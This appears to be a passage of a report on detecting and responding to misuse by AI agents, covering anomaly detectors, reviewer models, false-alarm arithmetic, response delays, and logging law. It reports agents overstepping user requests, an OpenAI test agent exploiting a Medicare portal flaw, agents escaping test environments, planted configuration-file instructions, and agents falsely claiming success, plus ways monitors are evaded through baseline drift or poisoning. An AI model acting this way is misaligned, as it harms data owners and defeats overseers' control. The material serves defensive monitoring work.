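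The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. A red team, whose members play the attacker, planted instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In one attack, these instructions made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such attacks, or 94.3%. Liu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it is recall, because it covers only attacks. They don't report how often TraceAegis raised an alarm on the company's normal runs, which the company would most need to know before switching it on.

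### Language models as reviewers

A reviewing model needs no baseline, so it can still be useful when the task changes. The best-documented one in everyday use is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most risky actions go to a second model before they run. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' output, where an attacker may have planted text. This caution seems justified. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple check of the data's origin in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

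The review has a fast stage, which errs towards blocking, and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the fast stage flagged.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

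These figures are Anthropic's own, though the company is frank about the 17% miss rate. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history.

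At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call, a session with 50 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996⁵⁰), if the errors are independent. Claude Code can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually finds another way, but a security team that had to investigate each alarm couldn't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with 1,053 paid testers whose approval requests included one clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less reason to care, so the gap is probably narrower in real work, but people would have to do far better than the testers did to match the reviewer. On attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, changes to the reviewer cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.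 Anthropic doesn't give a new false alarm rate, so some of that improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test by others that had a less favourable result. The testers gave Claude Code requests, some vaguer than others, to do things like clean up branches or cancel jobs. Of the 142 actions that went beyond the request, 115 (81%) went ahead. Some of those never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code lets certain actions through without review, but the reviewer still missed 70% of those it saw. A language model did the first round of labelling, and people can disagree about what a vague request permits, which also makes such cases hard for reviewers.

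Reviewers can also do badly at tasks that sound easy. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent wrongly announced success. When each detector was allowed to flag 10% of runs, the best language model found 13% of these cases, while a small classifier trained on the wording and structure of the runs found 72%. The classifier was also thousands of times faster.

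The reviewer's instructions affect how well it tells misuse from ordinary activity. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has its reviewer judge separately whether the agent stayed within the request and whether the action was safe in itself, because a user can ask for something harmful. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tells its reviewer to trust the final contents of files and the application logs over the agent's closing message. For support-bot, the reviewer would look at the attachment itself rather than rely on what the agent called it.

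Detectors also differ in when they check. TraceAegis and Zavrak's detector examine sessions after the fact. *TrajAD* (2026) checks every step as it happens so that it can halt the agent before the next one. Claude Code's reviewer can similarly stop a command before it runs. An early check can prevent harm, but there is less evidence to go on. For example, a check made when support-bot looked up the customer's record would have found nothing wrong yet.

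### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of misuse and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal sessions, and suppose that one session in 10,000 involves misuse. In a million sessions:

- 100 involve misuse, and the detector raises 95 true alerts.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector raises 9,999 false alerts.

The share of alerts that are true is 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of sessions with misuse, r the recall and f the false alarm rate:

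share of alerts that are true = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The detector is the same in every row of the next table. Only the share of misuse changes.

| Share of sessions with misuse | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 18.75%, as in the TraceAegis dataset (300 of 1,600) | 96% |
| 50%, as the TraceAegis test results imply | 99% |

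A detector whose alerts are nearly all correct in a published test can produce almost nothing but false alarms in an office, where abnormal activity is much rarer. If TraceAegis kept the error rates from its clinic test and one trace in 10,000 was abnormal, about one alert in 350 would be correct. With the error rates from its procurement test, about one in 750 would be.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and a journal published a version in 2000. Axelsson's example was a small network with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records, two thirds of its alarms would be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Axelsson expected that security staff would then learn to ignore all alarms, including the true ones.

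Catching more of the misuse barely raises the share of alerts that are true. If the detector in the table caught all misuse instead of 95%, that share would rise from 0.94% to 0.99% at a misuse rate of one in 10,000. Halving the false alarms would nearly double the share.

Nobody knows the true rate of misuse by agents, and one in 10,000 is only an assumption. The rate surely varies between firms and depends on what they count. One hint from real use comes from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026. Anthropic examined them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Such harm is what a security team would most want to find, and the great majority of flagged sessions didn't contain it, though the pipeline may have had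 other good reasons to flag them.

Anthropic also mentions that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is effective. It may be, but a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls would also block something in about 10% of sessions with no misuse, if sessions averaged about 26 calls.

By the same arithmetic, a session without an alert in the example has about one chance in 200,000 of involving misuse. The detector still missed five cases, and these affected customers.

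### What makes an alert worth reading

Requiring two independent signals can make an alert much more likely to be real misuse. Suppose a second detector has the same 95% recall and 1% false alarm rate, and the firm investigates only when both detectors flag a session. If their errors are independent, they catch 90% of misuse and raise false alarms on 0.01% of normal sessions. When one session in 10,000 is misuse, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 0.9% to 47%.

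Independence is a strong assumption, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. The office manager's export for the price announcement sets off both the volume rule and the volume baseline, since both measure volume. Either would be better paired with a reviewer that reads the request, or with a tracker such as NeuroTaint that follows the data.

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, using simulated employees, eight of them malicious in each run. Requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a suspect cut false accusations from 33.7 per run to 0.2 and raised F1 from 0.567 to 0.898. But confirming each case took longer, which is a serious drawback with agents that can do damage in seconds.

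Levine and colleagues use a similar pairing on Datadog's own agents. One of their alerts requires the same session to contain both a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool result with credentials or certain kinds of personal data. They exclude ordinary email addresses, which turn up in normal work. They treat departures from a baseline as leads rather than evidence of malice, which seems right. They publish no error rates.

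Ranking alerts by the sensitivity of the data can raise the share of true alerts among those reviewed first. Suppose 2% of sessions touch bank details or health records, and half of all misuse happens in those sessions. One in 400 of them then involves misuse, and 19% of their alerts are true, compared with 0.9% across all sessions. Delaying these alerts would also do the most harm. However, review of the other half of the misuse has to wait, and a firm that classifies its data poorly may rank alerts by the wrong labels.

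The stated task is probably the most useful extra evidence. When Anthropic tried giving its reviewer only the tool calls, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Support-bot's export and the office manager's export may involve identical tool calls, so a reviewer can distinguish them only by the request.

Part of this comparison doesn't need a language model. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) lists the actions a test scenario requires and subtracts them from the actions the agent took. Anything left over was unnecessary or forbidden. This method confirmed more than 89% of a reviewing model's findings of unnecessary or forbidden actions. Nobody writes such a list for every office request, but a firm could write one for each common type of support question. For example, answering "Why was I charged twice?" requires looking up the customer's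 record and payments, but never requires exporting data.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, so that a firm doesn't act on every signal. Waiting suits slow misuse, such as an agent that reads slightly too much each day, but not a destructive call like `volumeDelete`.

### Misuse made of normal steps

All of these detectors look for unusual behavior, so they can miss misuse that resembles ordinary activity. When support-bot looks up three unrelated customers in each of 1,400 sessions, every call uses a familiar tool in a familiar order. TraceAegis would not flag these sessions unless a rule required each lookup to match the customer in the message.

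Looking at longer sequences helps because steps that look harmless alone can indicate misuse together. Yan and colleagues make this point about attacks on computers, and they connect events into a graph for this reason. But the events have to be in one place. If support-bot reads customer data in one session and saves it in its notes, and another agent sends it out a week later, three separate logs may each contain one step that looks harmless.

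Someone can also move the baseline slowly. Suppose the firm updates it every week and raises an alert when support-bot reads the records of 20% more customers than the week before. If the agent reads 10% more each week, it never triggers the alert, and after half a year it reads about twelve times as many. A fixed upper limit would catch this, which is a good reason to keep a few simple rules alongside detectors that use a moving baseline.

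Misuse that was there from the start is even harder to detect. Yan and colleagues assume a short clean period for learning what is normal, and Zavrak assumes a supply of normal sessions. A new agent may not provide either. If contracts-bot had opened the payroll folder on every run since its first day because its instructions were too broad, payroll reads would be part of its baseline, and an alarm would be more likely when the reads stopped than while they continued.

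TraceAegis is particularly vulnerable to malicious traces among its examples because, by design, new traces can add relationships between tools but can never invalidate those it has already learned. This keeps the model stable as it grows, but a single malicious trace leaves a permanent exception unless someone finds the trace and rebuilds the model without it.

A firm can reduce the risk by having a person check the baseline before relying on it. For contracts-bot, the reviewer would list every folder the agent read during the learning period and compare the list with the permissions it needs, which would make the payroll folder stand out. The firm can also compare an agent with others that do the same job, as Kausar and colleagues do for employees in the same role, but this won't help if every copy has the same faulty instructions.

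## From alert to response

After a detector flags an agent, the agent keeps working until a person or program stops it. How much it does in the meantime depends on its speed and on four delays that a firm can measure.

### How 15 minutes becomes 18,000 records

Suppose a hospital has an agent that books appointments, and a planted instruction makes it read 20 patient records a second. The hospital stops it after 15 minutes.

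| Delay | What happens | Time | Records read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log delivery | The records system sends its log entries to the monitoring program | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
| Detection | The program applies its rules and raises an alert | 2 minutes | 2,400 |
| Human review | An analyst opens the alert, reads the trace and decides it is real | 6 minutes | 7,200 |
| Revocation | The analyst withdraws the agent's access, and the change takes effect | 2 minutes | 2,400 |
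| Total | | 15 minutes | 18,000 |

The arithmetic is simple:

records read = rate × (delivery + detection + review + revocation)

These invented times are fairly optimistic. If the alert fires at 02:00 and nobody reads it until 08:00, the agent could read another 432,000 records, or the whole database if that is smaller. A faster detector would save two minutes at most. Pausing the agent automatically when the alert fires would save the six minutes of review and cut the total to 10,800 records. Limiting the agent to one record a second, which is plenty for booking appointments, would cut the total to 900 even with the same response times.

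Log delivery is easy to overlook because it usually works. In November 2025, OpenAI split up part of the system behind its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. One of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish audit logs, so it dropped the entries. OpenAI says that a separate fault had disrupted its monitoring of log publishing, and that it had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem. Until then, even a perfect detector on the customer's side would have had none of those entries to examine. A firm can detect this kind of failure by having a test account perform a harmless action every ten minutes and raising an alarm if the log entry doesn't arrive.

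OpenAI has also reported a faster response. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company then paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. The hospital's agent could have read 21,600 records in the 18 minutes before the review began.

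How often a monitor runs also limits how quickly it can catch an action. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI checks such training runs at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, and the company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If checks ran exactly every 30 minutes, an action at a random moment would go unchecked for 15 minutes on average.

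### Why cancelling a credential may not stop the agent

The obvious response is to cancel the agent's credential, but the agent may be able to continue for several reasons:

- Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the server that issued it. If a token issued at 14:00 lasts an hour, such a service may accept it until 15:00, even if an administrator disabled the account at 14:12.
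- Databases commonly check a password only when a program connects, so a connection that is already open can survive a password change.
- The agent, its tool servers and any agents it handed work to may have other credentials.
- The agent still has whatever it has read. If the hospital withdraws only its access to patient records, it can still email the ones in its context.

Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session. The article covers a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity security software. In that survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. An agent that keeps its access could later misuse it by making a mistake or following a planted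 instruction.

To be reasonably sure that the agent has stopped, the hospital should stop the harness, block the agent at the tool gateway, close its open sessions, and cancel its credentials and those of any agents it gave work to. The hospital can then try a harmless request with the old credential and check that the service refuses it. It should keep the trace and the agent's memory, since deleting the machine that ran the agent could destroy the evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

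Stopping an agent can also do damage. If someone stopped the payslip agent after it had converted 23 of 40 bank account numbers to a new format, the payroll would contain two formats on payday.

ASD (2026) recommends live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt agents. In separate advice on internet-facing services, ASD's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends automated responses that are pre-approved, narrow in scope and reversible. Pausing one session meets these criteria, unlike deleting the agent's account. Because most alerts are false, an analyst should be able to reverse the automatic response in a minute.

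### When to check before the action

A check before each action removes the detection delay, but it also makes every harmless action wait and blocks some of them. It is worth having when:

p × r × L > d + f × b

- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- r is the share of harmful actions the check stops.
- L is the loss from a harmful action that nobody could undo afterwards.
- d is the cost of the delay to each action.
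- f is the share of harmless actions the check wrongly blocks.
- b is the cost of each wrongful block.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, a delay costs one cent and a wrongful block costs $50 of someone's time. Suppose also that the check has the error rates Anthropic reported for its reviewer in Claude Code, which missed 17% of real cases and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls.

| | Deleting a storage volume | Reading one supplier contract |
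|---|---|---|
| Loss that nobody could undo | $500,000 | $100 |
| Average loss prevented per action | $41.50 | $0.008 |
| Average cost of checking per action | $0.21 | $0.21 |

The firm should check the deletion but not the contract. The value of checking a deletion depends on whether anyone can reverse it. A check would have been valuable at PocketOS, where the deletion was immediate, but is less useful on a system that waits two days before deleting anything.

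Reads are hard to judge one at a time because each may be harmless while 18,000 together are a disaster. A one-second check on every read would also stretch 15 minutes of legitimate work to more than five hours. A better rule would let the booking agent read 50 patient records in a session and require approval for more. At 20 records a second, the agent would reach that limit in 2.5 seconds.

About 51% of the organisations in Delinea's survey check AI access against policy in real time. Yet fewer than one in five caught their most recent case of out-of-scope access as it happened, and many took a day or longer. Both can be true because a real-time check may cover only some tools, and it allows any access that an overly broad policy permits. Delinea sells products for enforcing such policies, so it has a commercial interest in showing a gap. But respondents can't report incidents that nobody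 noticed, so the true share caught as they happened may well be lower.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the access to 19 June because it was already early morning on that date in Australia.

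The agent was running an unreleased model in an internal test. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When it couldn't get the figures by the normal route, it found and used a flaw in the portal.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous event |
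|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the portal | 18 June | |
| OpenAI discovers the access | Mid-August | About eight weeks |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | About four weeks |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw, and the case reaches Australia's cyber security centre | 15 September | Four days |

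Neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed the access in June. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed past activity after another incident in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't emailed the agency.

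OpenAI then chose to wait four weeks before disclosing the intrusion, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the inquiry that it was better to inform people with partial information. For comparison, TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, just over a tenth of the time OpenAI took.

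OpenAI then sent its notice to a public inbox for reports of security flaws, which the agency's security team checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability" in the portal, and the team spent several days confirming the flaw. The case reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't learn of it until nine days after the email. A phone call to the right person might have saved most of that time.

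So far, no one has found patient records among the files. In its email, OpenAI reported that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also reported no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" and said the Medicare system itself was not compromised.

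OpenAI later changed its account of the credentials. Its fuller explanation listed credentials and source code among what the agent had accessed, according to Playtech's *OpenAI explică oficial cum agentul său a spart un portal*. OpenAI didn't say publicly whose credentials they were or what they gave access to. A first report of "no evidence" is therefore best treated as provisional, which is also a reason to send it early and correct it later.

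The reported number of affected sites changed too. Marles at first described the agents' contact with three other Australian websites as entirely normal, but by the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, including Medicare's. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response.

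The inquiries have so far produced more rules than technical findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but had not released the full report. The prime minister gave national security as the reason. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the recommendations include a requirement to report harm caused by AI within a set time. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

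Reviewing old activity is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covers agent tests back to November 2025. OpenAI also said it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

Such a review works only if the records still exist. Google Cloud has long kept Data Access logs for 30 days by default. If Services Australia had kept the portal's logs for the same period, the entries for 18 June would have expired nearly two months before OpenAI's email arrived.

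### The AISI test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster to an incident that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had acted against a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

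However, that hour is counted from the alert. The unauthorised activity had started on 25 July, so the earliest actions went undetected for about three days. A wider search of the 122 runs found 19 such actions in ten of them. AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught the problem after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked it sooner. AISI is now introducing this kind of monitoring.

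AISI probably had an easier signal to detect. Its agent's traffic left through a network that would stand out in almost any office, whereas OpenAI's agent was supposed to visit public websites, and the portal was a public website too. AISI's runs were also still under way and could be stopped, while OpenAI, by mid-August, could only work out what had happened.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover every internal deployment of its most advanced models that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When the company replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had originally broken into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the September case is better evidence because it was new, whereas OpenAI's engineers knew about the Hugging Face incident when they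 improved the system.

### Legal duties to keep and review logs

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to monitor them and to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agent that lists supplier contracts would normally fall outside these rules.

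These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A firm that plans to rely on its cloud provider's logs should check how long the provider keeps them, since even Microsoft 365's standard 180 days is slightly less than six months.

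In the United States, section 164.312(b) of the HIPAA Security Rule already requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information. A neighbouring provision requires them to review such records regularly, but neither provision sets an interval. A hospital might argue that monthly log reviews comply, although its booking agent could read 18,000 records in 15 minutes. HIPAA also requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, but whether that includes raw logs is debatable.

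A log of an agent's tool calls may be of little use if nobody can tell which case each call was for. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents' tool calls were logged, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace them to the applicants' cases. American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the actual reasons. A record that an agent fetched a document at 10:02 does little to establish those reasons if nobody knows whose application the agent was working on.

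The audit also found that the agents had consulted an outdated policy, which led them to demand unnecessary checks from customers. An auditor can detect this from a log only if it records the policy's version as well as the action. Guda and colleagues therefore propose attaching a case number to every event, including messages between agents, and testing whether an auditor can reconstruct the decision from that number alone. They prove that their test correctly identifies records that meet their own five rules, but not that those rules would satisfy a regulator.

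The same paper connects logging with the ability to stop an agent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it, so a high-risk agent that nobody has authority to stop would breach the Act even if it never misbehaved. The revised federal guidance for American banks on managing model risk, issued in April 2026, is less useful here because it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

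### Watching employees through their agents

A firm that logs more about its agents also learns more about the people who use them. An employee might ask an agent to reword a request for sick leave, or to explain the maternity policy before she has told her manager she is pregnant. A content log would keep both requests with her name and the time.

Employees who use an agent at work should know whether anyone can read their prompts. A similar problem arose with older technology in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer read private messages that an engineer had sent from a chat account he had set up for work, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go.

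The logging duties don't clearly require a firm to keep the full text of every prompt. A hospital that keeps the full text to help with investigations could replace employees' names with codes in routine alerts, and require two people to approve before anyone opens a conversation to investigate a particular incident.

Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. Deleting it after 30 days would protect employees better, but OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare access, and by then a 30-day limit would have deleted the conversation that explained it. Six months would have been enough in that case, but it would mean storing six months of everyone's private questions. The firm could keep the text longer for agents that handle health or payroll data and delete it quickly for the rest.

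A firm should decide in advance what the logs must not be used for. The AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a firm that used its agent monitor to score workers' productivity could bring the monitor under the Act. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Heavy surveillance may make the monitoring worse. In Delinea's survey, 60% of employees had felt pressure to use AI tools with sensitive information without knowing whether it was allowed, and 76% had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Some had seen a tool access more than they expected and never reported it. If employees think the firm will use the logs to punish them, they have a reason to keep quiet about such mistakes, or to paste the data into an AI tool on a personal laptop, where the firm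 has no log.
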